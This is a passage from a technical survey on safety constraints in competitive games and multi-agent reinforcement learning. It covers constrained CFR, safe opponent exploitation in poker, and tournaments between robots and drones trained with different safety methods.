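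They also give a penalty version that includes Constrained CFR as a special case. A designer can fix the penalty in advance at κ times the largest possible change in payoff, which leaves an average violation of about 1/κ. This version penalises the learner for exceeding the limit but gives no credit for slack, so the bound also limits the average excess over all rounds, and rounds under the limit can't offset rounds over it.

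| Method | Constraints it accepts | What obeys them | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained CFR | Convex, across the whole game | The average, in the limit | One multiplier per constraint |
| CFR+ with decision-point limits | Linear, at each decision | Every round's strategy | One tally per corner |
| Regret circuit with projection | Convex, across the whole game | Every round's strategy | A projection in each round |

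### Why double oracle does not carry over directly

Double oracle relies on finding best responses in the full game. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) notes that without constraints, the best response can always be a pure strategy, which is often quick to find. With a budget, the only best response may be a mixed strategy. Davis and colleagues point out that finding it can require solving a linear program about as large as the one for the whole game, so they left double oracle out of their comparison.

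The capped Risky/Careful game shows the problem with continuing to look for pure strategies. Always playing Risky breaks the cap, so the row player's only permitted pure strategy is Careful. The column player replies with L, and the algorithm stops at a payoff of −1, below the constrained value of −1/3.

For a linear budget, the standard technique of column generation avoids this problem. The designer lets strategies that break the budget into the population and applies the budget to the mixture. Solving the restricted game then gives a multiplier λ as well as a strategy for each player. The next best response maximises payoff minus λ times cost, and a pure strategy can always achieve this maximum. If no strategy improves on the current mixture by this measure, the constrained game is solved, by linear programming duality.

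In the capped game, suppose the row player starts with Careful alone and the column player with both L and R. Careful leaves the budget unused, so λ is 0 and the best response to L is Risky. Once the algorithm adds Risky to the population, the restricted game gives the correct mixture, with λ = 4. Risky and Careful then both yield −1 against L after the penalty, so the algorithm stops at −1/3.

This approach would suit the transit game. An algorithm that already finds best responses with a penalty for not returning could still be used, with the restricted game setting the penalty each time. Double oracle can still be slow for other reasons. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs unconstrained games in which the number of iterations grows exponentially with the number of states if the algorithm breaks ties in the worst way.

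### Populations of learned policies

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use the same loop, with best responses trained by reinforcement learning. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that PSRO still converges when the new policies are not best responses, as long as it keeps adding new ones. A designer therefore has some freedom to train policies with safety in mind, but the result PSRO converges to depends on which policies the designer admits. If the designer admits only deterministic policies that meet the budget on their own, PSRO would also stop at −1 in the capped game.

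When each policy's expected cost depends only on that policy, any mixture of policies that are within the budget is also within it. The player picks one policy at the start of each game, so the mixture's expected cost is the weighted average of its members' expected costs. A mixture can therefore include a policy that exceeds the budget, as long as the others bring the average back within it. A state-wise constraint does not allow this, because a mixture violates it whenever one of its members does.

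In practice, these costs have to be estimated. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that simulating games between members of the population takes more time than training the best responses. When each of two players goes from nine policies to ten, that iteration adds 19 pairings. At 1,000 games per pairing, a figure the paper uses in an example, that is 19,000 games. If a pairing's true collision rate is 1 per cent, 1,000 games give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points takes about ten times as many games.

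Liu and colleagues save time by dropping these simulations and keeping only a fixed number of policies. When the population is full, they use results recorded during training to remove a weak policy. Their method has no safety constraint, and a designer who added one would need to change the removal rule, because a cautious policy that often loses may be what keeps the mixture within its budget.

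### When the cost depends on the opponent

If collisions depend on both robots, a policy can meet its collision budget when it joins the population and exceed it later, when the opponent's mixture changes. Suppose a policy collides in 0.5 per cent of races against opponent X and 5 per cent against opponent Y. Against a mixture with 10 per cent Y, it collides in 0.95 per cent of races, which is within a budget of 1 per cent. Against an even mixture, it collides in 2.75 per cent. The game between the two populations now has a coupled constraint, one that depends on both sides' mixtures, and it may no longer have a single value.

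The designer can make the constraint one-sided again by requiring the mixture to stay within budget against every opposing policy, which adds one linear limit per opposing policy. Mixing can help meet these limits. If policy A collides in 2 per cent of races against X and never against Y, and policy B does the reverse, neither meets a worst-case budget of 1 per cent. An even mixture of A and B does meet it, because it collides in 1 per cent of races against either opponent.

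That guarantee covers only the opponents in the population. A new opponent might recognise A or B from its first few moves, then imitate X against A and Y against B, which would bring the collision rate back to 2 per cent. The designer would need to keep training opponents to cause violations and adding them to the population.

Constrained CFR can enforce the worst-case rule against every possible opponent in a game that fits in memory. For a fixed opponent, expected cost is linear in the player's sequence-form strategy. The worst case is the maximum of these linear functions, which is convex, and the algorithm accepts any convex constraint. Each round needs one extra calculation to find the opponent's most harmful reply, and step 3 then penalises each action for the cost it would incur against that reply.

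In the gap game, the player's guaranteed payoff would still be −0.99, the same as when it alone respects the collision limit. The algorithm finds the best strategy under the worst-case rule, but it cannot recover the payoff lost by imposing that rule.

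## Safety as a guaranteed minimum payoff

An equilibrium strategy guarantees the game value against any opponent, but it may win little from a weak one. In rock-paper-scissors, it averages 0 even against someone who always plays rock. A player who switches to paper wins every round at first, but starts losing if the opponent notices and switches to scissors. Requiring a guaranteed minimum payoff limits this risk, and poker researchers usually call a strategy safe if it meets that requirement.

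Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, defines the permitted strategies as

S(r) = {x : min over y of xᵀAy ≥ v − r}

where v is a reference value and r is the budget, the amount of guaranteed payoff that the player is willing to give up. If the player knows an exact equilibrium strategy, v can be the game value. Otherwise it is whatever the player's starting strategy guarantees.

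The opponent's most damaging reply can always be a pure strategy, so the floor amounts to one linear inequality for each of the opponent's pure strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, where the value is 0, there are three:

- Against rock, P(paper) − P(scissors) ≥ −r.
- Against paper, P(scissors) − P(rock) ≥ −r.
- Against scissors, P(rock) − P(paper) ≥ −r.

The set of safe strategies is a polytope because it is bounded and defined by finitely many linear inequalities. In this example, for budgets up to 1/3, it is a triangle centred on the equilibrium. In poker, the opponent has too many pure strategies to list, but Guo uses linear programming duality to describe the same kind of set with roughly one inequality per sequence of the opponent's actions. Finding the best safe response to a known opponent is therefore a linear program, and the gain is concave in the budget.

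### What a budget buys

Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The player's expected payoff is 1/4 from paper, 0 from rock and −1/4 from scissors, or (P(paper) − P(scissors))/4 overall. Under the floor, P(paper) can exceed P(rock) by at most r, and P(rock) can exceed P(scissors) by at most r. P(paper) can therefore exceed P(scissors) by at most 2r, so the player can gain at most r/2.

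| Budget r | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.1 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first third of the budget produces two-thirds of the possible gain. At r = 1/3 the player has stopped playing scissors and can only move probability from rock to paper, so each further unit of budget adds only 1/8 of a point.

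A simpler way to limit risk is to toss a biased coin before each round and play either the equilibrium strategy or the full best response. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) describes this as a baseline. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, so a player with a budget of 0.2 can play paper a fifth of the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. This gains 0.05 per round on average, half as much as the best safe response.

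Whether the player should use the budget depends on how much it trusts its model of the opponent. With r = 0.2, the player gains 0.1 if the model is right and loses 0.2 if the opponent plays the worst reply instead. Using the budget therefore raises the player's expected payoff only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time.

### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) represents the player's trust in the opponent model as a probability p. In its modified game, the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can do anything it likes otherwise. The player's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy at p = 0 and a full best response to the model at p = 1. Solvers such as CFR can find it with little modification.

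A restricted response earns at least as much against the opponent model as any other strategy with the same or lower exploitability. It maximises p times the payoff against the model plus (1 − p) times the worst-case payoff. A strategy that earned more against the model without a lower worst case would score higher on this sum, so the restricted response would not have maximised it.

Choosing p gives a designer less control than choosing a budget. In the rock-paper-scissors example, any p below 2/3 gives the equilibrium strategy, any p between 2/3 and 8/9 gives the strategy for a budget of 1/3, and any higher p gives "always paper". The strategy for a budget of 0.2 is a solution only at p = 2/3, where it is one of infinitely many. Flat penalties have the same problem, because p sets a fixed penalty of (1 − p)/p for each unit of exploitability. The problem matters less in poker, where a designer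 can usually get close to a chosen budget by trying different values of p.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand (mb/h); always folding loses 750 mb/h. For each of seven target programs, they computed a full best response and a restricted response, choosing p so that the restricted response's exploitability was close to 100 mb/h. The table gives winnings for five of these targets. The last two columns give each response's average result against the other seven players in the tournament, including a near-equilibrium player.

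| Target | Near-equilibrium player against target | Full response against target | Restricted response against target | Full response against others | Restricted response against others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −167 | 37 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −63 | 32 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −472 | 7 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −318 | 11 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | −11 | 52 |

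The restricted responses beat every target by more than the near-equilibrium player did, and still made money on average against everyone else. But against each group of seven other opponents, they won 2 to 47 mb/h less than the near-equilibrium player, which won between 46 and 59 mb/h. The limit of 100 mb/h applied only in a simplified version of hold'em that groups similar hands together, so the strategies may be more exploitable in the full game.

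These models came from millions of observed hands. Johanson and Bowling found that with fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p could make a restricted response both more exploitable and less profitable, partly because the model assumed the opponent would call in any situation where it had not been observed. Their alternative, the data biased response, sets p separately at each of the opponent's decisions. In one version, p is zero at decisions with no observations and rises to its maximum after ten. This version made small gains even from 100 observed games, and became only slightly more exploitable as long as the maximum was below 1.

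### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A budget of 0.2 per round does not limit total losses. An opponent who always finds the reply most damaging to the player wins 200 points on average over 1,000 rounds. In 2015, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm published a stricter approach, in which the player risks only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes. They had earlier conjectured that no one could exploit an opponent without risking the game value. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes and extends the method.

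Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move, "forfeit", which always gives the player one point. The player keeps a tally k, which starts at zero, and updates it after each round:

k ← k + (player's expected payoff against the opponent's move) − (game value)

In each round, the player can use any strategy with an exploitability of at most k. k starts at 0, so the player has to play the equilibrium strategy until the opponent makes a mistake. If the opponent forfeits once, k rises to 1, which is enough to play "always paper" for a round. If the opponent replies with scissors, k falls back to 0 and the player returns to equilibrium. If the opponent plays rock, k rises to 2.

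The tally can never go negative, because the player cannot lose more in any round than the strategy's exploitability. The tally equals the player's total expected payoff above the game value, so the player does at least as well on average as the equilibrium guarantee, over any number of rounds. Using the expected payoff instead of the actual result prevents the player from counting a lucky win as a mistake by the opponent. In games with hidden cards, the player also updates the tally as if the opponent would have made its best reply in every situation the player did not see.

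Without the forfeit move, k stays at zero even against an opponent who always plays rock, because the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors earns 0 against every move. The method works only when the opponent makes moves that lose against some equilibrium strategy.

Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling's 2004 method avoids this by adding a small allowance each round, such as β/t in round t. After 1,000 rounds the allowances add up to about 7.5β, an average of 0.0075β per round. This average shrinks to zero as play continues, but Jeary and Turrini point out that the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

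The algorithms also differ in how they use the tally k. One waits until k is large enough to cover the risk of the full best response. Another plays the best response that risks no more than the current k. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that responses with a changing risk limit like this can guarantee safety in repeated zero-sum games.

For large games, where nobody has an exact equilibrium strategy, Jeary and Turrini replace the game value in the tally k with the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) uses a similar standard, under which exploiting an opponent must not make the player more exploitable than it would otherwise have been. These guarantees are only as good as the starting strategy. A player who starts by playing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, has a worst case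 of −0.25, so the guarantee is an average of at least −0.25 per round. If the opponent then plays rock, k rises by 0.25 even though the player's expected payoff is 0.

### Learning about an opponent within the floor

All of these methods need a model of the opponent, and collecting the data for it can push the payoff below the guaranteed minimum. Johanson and Bowling got their best models by watching the opponent play a program that never folded and chose randomly between calling and raising. Davis and colleagues used similar data for opponent modelling with Constrained CFR. Such a program reveals a great deal about its opponent but loses heavily if that opponent is good.

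Guo requires every hand to respect the payoff floor, including hands played to gather information. The main obstacle to learning about an opponent in poker is that players who fold don't show their cards. An estimate based only on hands that reach a showdown will imply that the opponent never folds a strong hand, even if it often does. More showdowns make this estimate more precise but don't correct the error.

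The solution is to play on to a showdown often enough to see every hand the opponent does not fold, then work out the folded hands by subtraction. Suppose that at some decision the opponent holds a strong hand in 50 per cent of cases, and calls with a strong hand in 20 per cent of cases. It must fold a strong hand in the remaining 30 per cent of cases, so it folds 60 per cent of its strong hands.

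The floor limits how often the player can steer the game to a particular decision. Guo proves that this maximum frequency is concave and piecewise linear in the budget. If the starting strategy never reaches the decision, halving a small budget doubles the number of hands needed to learn what the opponent does there.

Guo tested this on simplified hold'em endgames with an ante of 1 chip, a budget of 0.5 chips per hand and a million hands of data. Against an opponent who folded too often on the last betting round, the method guaranteed a gain of 0.692 chips per hand at the chosen confidence level, compared with 0.485 when the player learned only from public actions. The actual gain was 0.810, and a player who knew the opponent's exact strategy could have gained 0.828 while respecting the same floor. With a budget of 0.1, the guaranteed gain fell to 0.271.

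In another test, the opponent called and folded at normal rates overall but changed how often it did each with strong and weak hands. Public actions alone could never reveal this. Guo's method detected it in all 30 runs, with no false alarms in 30 control runs.

The estimates assume that the opponent's strategy is fixed. Every strategy in S(r) has the same worst-case guarantee, which holds even if the opponent adapts or the player's model of the opponent is wrong. A wrong model can still reduce the gain. The guarantee was weak in these tests, because an opponent who adapted could have won 0.5 chips per hand from the player throughout.

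A restricted response with a fixed p has no such guarantee, because its exploitability depends on the model. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) therefore calculate each restricted response's exploitability before playing it, and discard any response whose exploitability exceeds the budget. Their method starts from equilibrium and departs from it only when the opponent's action frequencies differ from equilibrium by more than chance would explain. They tested it in Leduc hold'em against 24 opponents, with 800 hands per match and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand.

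| Method | Average gain (chips per hand) | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a fully known opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Equal mixture of equilibrium and best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The mixture gained slightly more than Li and Huang's method but exceeded the budget 13.6 times over. Fixing p at 0.5 did almost as well and happened to stay within the budget. On a smaller set of opponents, fixing p at 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65 per cent, which the check would have prevented.

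Much of the gap to 1.169 comes from not knowing the opponent. The method profited against only 13 of the 24 opponents. Small deviations spread over many decisions were especially hard to confirm. In a separate test on 12 opponents with such deviations, the method acted against only 1 within 800 hands and 7 within 5,000.

Li and Huang also tested the method against opponents that adapt. One played badly until the method began to exploit it, then switched to the best reply. The method lost 0.009 chips per hand overall, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25. Expected losses stayed within the calculated limit in all 36,000 hands of these tests, which covered three small games.

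Match results would be a poor substitute for calculating exploitability. Johanson and Bowling put the standard deviation in limit hold'em at about 6,000 mb per game, so it takes about 14,000 games to distinguish a loss of 100 mb per game from bad luck. Calculating exploitability exactly took about 3 milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, but the calculation has to cover the whole game tree, and Li and Huang used it only in games small enough to solve.

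### Why a payoff floor does not prevent harm

A payoff floor does not limit damage to others, and exploiting an opponent within it can increase that damage.

In the Risky/Careful game, the equilibrium strategy plays Risky a third of the time and guarantees a payoff of 1/3. With a payoff budget of 0.2, the player can play Risky anywhere from 28 to 43 per cent of the time. If the column player plays L half the time, Risky earns 1 point on average and Careful earns nothing, so the best safe response plays Risky 43 per cent of the time. If each play of Risky endangers a bystander, this response endangers the bystander 30 per cent more often than the equilibrium strategy does, even though it meets the payoff floor.

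Protecting the bystander can also make the payoff floor impossible to guarantee. With a cap of 1/6 on Risky, the most the player can guarantee is −1/3, which is 2/3 below the game value. If the floor is set less than 2/3 below the game value, no strategy can meet both the floor and the cap. Both limits are linear, so a designer can use one linear program to check whether any strategy satisfies them.

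## Tournaments between robots trained with different safety methods

An experiment has to measure both winning and safety, because a robot can do well at one and badly at the other. To measure both in their four-legged robot race, Wu and colleagues trained simulated robots by several methods and played them against each other. For each method, they counted the games its robots won and the games in which its robots broke a safety rule by falling, leaving the field or colliding.

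### Learning safety and winning together

Four of the methods train a single policy to win and stay safe at the same time. An adaptive opponent can cause problems for each of them.

Early termination ends a training game as soon as the robot breaks a rule, so the robot gets no further reward. In a race, the main reward comes at the finish. A robot that is about to lose therefore has no reason to avoid a crash if crashing scores no worse than losing.

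A reward penalty, here a fixed deduction for each violation, is difficult to tune when the opponent adapts, as the Risky/Careful game showed.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits only the average number of violations, and a low average can hide a weakness that an opponent can trigger at will. For example, if a robot falls in one race in a hundred, and only when its rival cuts across from the left, an opponent that discovers this can do so in every race.

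PPO-Lagrangian adds a self-adjusting Lagrangian penalty for safety violations to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. The penalty is always based on opponents' recent behaviour. If an opponent learns to provoke violations, the penalty rises and the robot becomes overly cautious, so the opponent can run past it. Violations then fall, and the penalty comes down.

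With all four methods, the robot learns what is dangerous only from the opponents it meets in training. Those opponents are mainly trying to win races, so they may never try the moves that would make the robot fall.

### Learning safety first

Wu and colleagues' method, Safety to Competence (S2C), first trains a safety filter without reference to the race. The MAGICS algorithm trains three neural networks together: a fallback policy trained to keep the robot safe, an opponent trained only to make it fail, and a network that estimates how safe each action is. MAGICS converges to a local solution, where neither the fallback policy nor the opponent can gain from a small change, so the filter only approximates the perfect one in the theorem.

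The second stage trains the robots to race with the filter on. Each robot runs its own copy of PPO and treats its rival as part of the environment. It gains a point for reaching the line first and loses a point if its rival does. A temporary reward for walking well helps it get started. In about a third of the simulations, the rival comes from a pool of earlier versions, with preference for those that win about half their games.

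Triggering the filter carries no penalty, but a correction can slow the robot down or spoil a manoeuvre, so the robot learns to race in ways that rarely need correcting. It keeps the same filter in competition. Wu and colleagues report that feints and sudden stops and turns appeared earlier in S2C's training than in the other methods'. They suggest that this was because the filter meant the robot didn't have to learn the limits by crashing. Some runs of the other methods settled into very cautious play or a fixed gait that particular opponents could exploit.

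### The results

The tournament had nine entries: S2C, the four joint methods, and those four with S2C's filter added after training. Wu and colleagues used five training runs per method, each with a different random seed, and kept the learning algorithm, network design and training schedule the same throughout. Every pair of methods played 3,900 games, or 156 for each pairing of seeds.

The robots played the tournament twice, each time with a different game. In the symmetric game, both robots race for the opposite line. In the asymmetric game, an attacker has to reach a line before time runs out while a defender tries to stop it. The safe rate is the percentage of games without a safety violation.

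| Method | Symmetric: wins (%) | Symmetric: safe (%) | Asymmetric: wins (%) | Asymmetric: safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Early termination | 56.0 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Early termination, filter added | 51.3 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 69.1 |
| Reward penalty | 52.8 | 75.9 | 51.4 | 68.9 |
| Reward penalty, filter added | 53.5 | 89.2 | 41.6 | 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 | 65.3 | 22.3 | 46.9 |
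| CPO, filter added | 40.5 | 84.3 | 30.6 | 71.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, filter added | 44.6 | 91.5 | 49.5 | 75.7 |

S2C won the most games in both versions. In the symmetric game its Elo rating was 139, against 37 for the runner-up, the reward-penalty method with the filter added. That lead corresponds to S2C winning about 64 per cent of games between the two.

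S2C's lead in the asymmetric game is less certain. Early termination won 68.1 per cent of those games on average, but its win rate had a standard deviation of 12.5 points across training runs, so its best runs may have played about as well as S2C.

PPO-Lagrangian with the filter added had the highest safe rate in the symmetric game but won fewer than half its games, so avoiding violations was not enough to win. S2C lost 23.5 per cent of its symmetric games and had a violation in 10 per cent, so it lost at least 13.5 per cent of them without breaking a rule.

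A safe rate of 90 per cent means that one game in ten still included a fall, an exit from the field or a collision. Rivals may have caused some of the collisions, but with a perfect filter S2C would have caused none of the violations.

The tournament gives limited evidence of how much safety constraints reduce competitive performance, because a violation loses the game and ignoring safety would rarely have helped any of the methods. The safe rates imply that 18 to 36 per cent of symmetric games and 30 to 59 per cent of asymmetric games included a violation, depending on how many were collisions that counted against both robots. Avoiding violations was therefore a direct way to win, and S2C's lead is over other methods that were also designed for safety. Measuring how much the safety rule itself reduces performance would require a robot trained without it, playing in games where a collision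 does not decide the result.

Wu and colleagues also estimated exploitability in the symmetric game by finding each trained policy's strongest opponent in the tournament. S2C's strongest opponent had a win rate 11 percentage points higher than S2C's, which means it won about 56 per cent of games. For the other methods, the margin was 54 to 75 points, with the strongest opponents winning 77 to 88 per cent of games. Some opponents had no filter, so S2C performed reasonably well even against reckless play.

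However, this measure favours the strongest entrant. S2C never had to face an opponent stronger than itself, as the other methods did. A harder test would be to train a new opponent to beat each finished policy.

### Adding a filter to a finished policy

In the symmetric game, adding the filter after training raised the safe rates of the four joint methods by 3.4 to 22.4 percentage points. Their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points, which is small compared with the variation between training runs. PPO-Lagrangian's violation rate fell by 22.4 points, but its win rate rose by only about a third as much, even though a violation loses the game.

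The asymmetric game shows most clearly how much a late filter can reduce win rates. With the filter, early termination's win rate fell from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent, and its safe rate did not improve. PPO-Lagrangian's win rate fell by 13.5 points and the reward-penalty method's by 9.8, while the safe rate of each rose by about 8 points. Only CPO won more games with the filter, and without it CPO had broken a rule in more than half of its games. In both versions of the game, the more often a method had won without the filter, the worse the filter's effect on its win rate.

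Wu and colleagues explain that these policies never learned to work with a filter, so they keep proposing unsafe actions and the filter keeps interrupting them. In the asymmetric game, S2C's safety rate with the same filter was also higher, at 87.9 per cent against 69 to 77 per cent for the others. With an imperfect filter, safety depends partly on how often the policy gets into positions where the filter has to act.

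The pattern also appears without an opponent. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) had a simulated drone follow a figure-eight path that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. The maximum score was 250.

| Training | Score without the filter | Score with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 222.1 | 200.2 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 222.2 | 210.3 |
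| Filter on, penalty for corrections | 31.2 | 214.1 |

Adding the filter to a policy that had never learned about the limits reduced its score by 22 points. Training with the filter recovered 14 of them, and training with a well-chosen penalty for violations instead recovered 10. In tests on a real drone, the policy trained with the filter scored 20 per cent higher than one trained with neither filter nor penalty, but only about 1 per cent higher than one trained with a penalty. Much of the benefit therefore came from teaching the policy about the limits in some form.

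In Wu and colleagues' tournament, robots trained with the joint methods had already learned about the limits, but for three of the four methods they still won fewer games when the filter was added in the asymmetric version. A contest may make the mismatch worse, because an opponent can exploit a robot while the filter is correcting it.

Training with a filter also makes a policy depend on it. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off, the score of the policy trained with it fell from 214.1 to 31.2. Making the correction penalty ten times larger almost removed this dependence on average, but lowered the score with the filter on by about 3 points. None of the nine entries in Wu and colleagues' tournament was S2C with its filter switched off, so the results do not show how S2C would play if the filter failed.

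The performance lost by adding a safety check after training also depends on how difficult the situations are, and in a contest the opponent can choose to create difficult ones. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) tested simulated ships that had learned to navigate without a safety check. In handcrafted scenarios, switching the check on reduced their goal-reaching rate by about 40 per cent. An emergency controller took over in about 10 per cent of time steps, compared with 6 per cent for a ship trained with the check. In a second set of scenarios, where collisions were rarer even without the check, the goal-reaching rate fell by only about 5 per cent.

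### A different way to combine the two goals

Wu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the joint methods to training a single policy both to stay safe and to win. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, obtained good results from a single policy by changing how they calculate the value of each action. Their method estimates both the reward an action will lead to and how safe the robot will remain afterwards. The action's value is roughly the smaller of the two estimates, so a large reward cannot make up for an unsafe outcome. The safety estimate must be scaled so that it is large enough not to limit the value of safe actions as well.

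JointSAC earned more reward than a safety filter on ten of 11 simulated balancing and movement tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot, and almost exactly the same on the other. On a one-legged hopping task, JointSAC scored 3,267 and the filter 1,170. JointSAC's average safety cost never exceeded 0.03 per trial, while the filter's reached 0.35 on one task. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded its limit of zero on all 11 tasks, which is consistent with its poor safety record in the robot race.

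These results show that learning safety and performance together can work, but they don't show whether this approach would beat S2C. Rao and colleagues criticise filters mainly for interrupting policies that ignore safety, and S2C avoids this by training with the filter on. Oh and colleagues proved that, for a single robot, training this way loses no performance if the filter is perfect. The adversary in JointSAC's tests also wasn't trying to win a race itself. A match between JointSAC and S2C would be more informative than either set of results.

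### Tests against a human

Wu and colleagues then ran the asymmetric game on a real robot against a human opponent, with ten trials per method in each role. Trackers on the robot and the human supplied their positions. The robot's onboard computer ran the policy and, for S2C, the filter 50 times a second. The robot succeeded as an attacker if it reached the line, and as a defender if it held the human off until time ran out. The table gives the number of trials out of ten.

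| Method | Attacking: reached the line | Attacking: safe | Defending: held out | Defending: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Reward penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

None of the robots had trained against a person. S2C did best in both roles, but chance could easily explain a difference as small as seven successes versus five. The gap between S2C and CPO is much harder to explain by chance.

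CPO's results as a defender show why safety rates should be reported with a measure of success. The robot was safe in all ten trials because it crossed the field passively and never challenged the human, who got past it every time. As an attacker, the CPO robot broke a rule in every trial.

The human moved faster against S2C than against the others, reaching an average peak speed of 2.14 metres per second when S2C attacked and 0.74 when PPO-Lagrangian did. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that S2C faced the most demanding play. It may also reflect how long the trials lasted, because the human has less time to reach full speed when the robot falls early.

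### Chases between drones

In the robot race, a player wins if its rival breaks a rule, so it has an incentive to make its rival break one. Gavin and Bronz (2026) deliberately removed that incentive in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Three simulated drones carrying nets have ten seconds to catch a fourth. A drone that crashes or leaves the arena receives a large penalty, but the other side gains nothing, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

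The evader still learned to use the pursuers' safety rule against them by flying close to the walls, where they tended not to follow. This is direct evidence that a learning opponent can exploit a safety constraint. Gavin and Bronz responded to this tactic by penalising only the evader for leaving a central zone that makes up about 5 per cent of the arena's volume. The catch rates below therefore come from a game that already restricted the evader to protect the pursuers.

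The table shows how different pursuers performed against the strongest evader, over 10,000 games each. The remaining games ended with the evader crashing alone.

| Pursuers | Caught the evader (%) | Evader survived (%) | Pursuers crashed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that steers away from walls and teammates | 0.5 | 96.6 | 1.8 |
| Trained against a scripted evader | 3.5 | 11.9 | 84.4 |
| Trained by self-play against the latest evader only | 22.5 | 45.0 | 32.3 |
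| Trained against a pool of evaders, controlling velocity | 17.7 | 77.6 | 4.6 |
| Trained against a pool of evaders, controlling thrust and rotation | 88.4 | 3.4 | 7.9 |

The safest pursuers almost never caught an evader. The best pursuers crashed in 7.9 per cent of games, more often than the safest ones but far less often than those trained against weaker opponents. The best pursuers had played half their training games against the latest evader and the rest against a pool of earlier evaders, facing the hardest of these most often.

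A safety test against a familiar opponent can greatly understate the risk of crashing. The pursuers trained against a scripted evader crashed in 14 per cent of games against that evader, but in 84 per cent against the strongest one, which made sharper turns but earned no reward for causing crashes. Training against varied opponents made pursuers both safer and better at catching evaders. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports half as many collisions in simulated drone races after training with other racers.

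Gavin and Bronz varied the opponents and the controls but not the safety method, so their results don't measure how much the crash penalty reduced the catch rate. *Reinforcement learning in pursuit-evasion differential game* (2025) compares pursuers with and without safety constraints, but only in a single simulated chase. The constrained pursuer avoided an obstacle and caught the evader after 23.5 seconds, while the unconstrained pursuer hit the obstacle. One chase is too few to estimate how often the constraint would let an evader escape.

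### Scoring safety in air combat and air hockey

How much a contest reveals about safety depends on how it counts violations. In the simulated dogfights of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, an aircraft could lose to gunfire or by dropping below an altitude floor. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports these losses separately. In its results against a conservative and an aggressive opponent, the altitude floor accounted for only 29 of 756 losses, so the win rates mostly reflect fighting skill.

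*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated tournament between robot arms held in 2023. Teams received penalty points when an arm left the permitted area, exceeded its joint limits or took too long to compute a move. A team with more than 135 penalty points in a match lost to any opponent with fewer than 135, whatever the score. If both teams exceeded 135, they drew.

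The team GXU-LIPE scored 92 goals and conceded 49 over the tournament but won none of its 11 matches. AJoy scored 10 goals, conceded 357 and won five matches. Ranking the teams by goals alone would have put GXU-LIPE far ahead of AJoy.

A third team, Air-HocKIT, outscored AJoy 57–2 in the first round but lost the match because it had 238.5 penalty points. After fixing a fault in its policy, it beat AJoy 94–1 with 12 penalty points. Air-HocKIT reduced its violations without giving up goals, although correcting a fault is different from adding a constraint to a policy that already works.

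AiRLIHockey won the tournament and all 11 of its matches by relying mainly on planning and classical control, with physical limits built into how it chose its movements. Liu and colleagues found that teams using engineered components of this kind generally followed the rules better. Policies that had learned safety through penalties could fail badly in unfamiliar situations even if they behaved well in familiar ones.

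The organisers later ran the top three teams' programs on real robots, adding a safety layer that checked each action before the arm moved. All three performed considerably worse than in simulation. Delays and differences between the simulator and the real table also affected play, so the results do not show how much of the decline came from the safety layer.

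## Racing and the trade between speed and collisions

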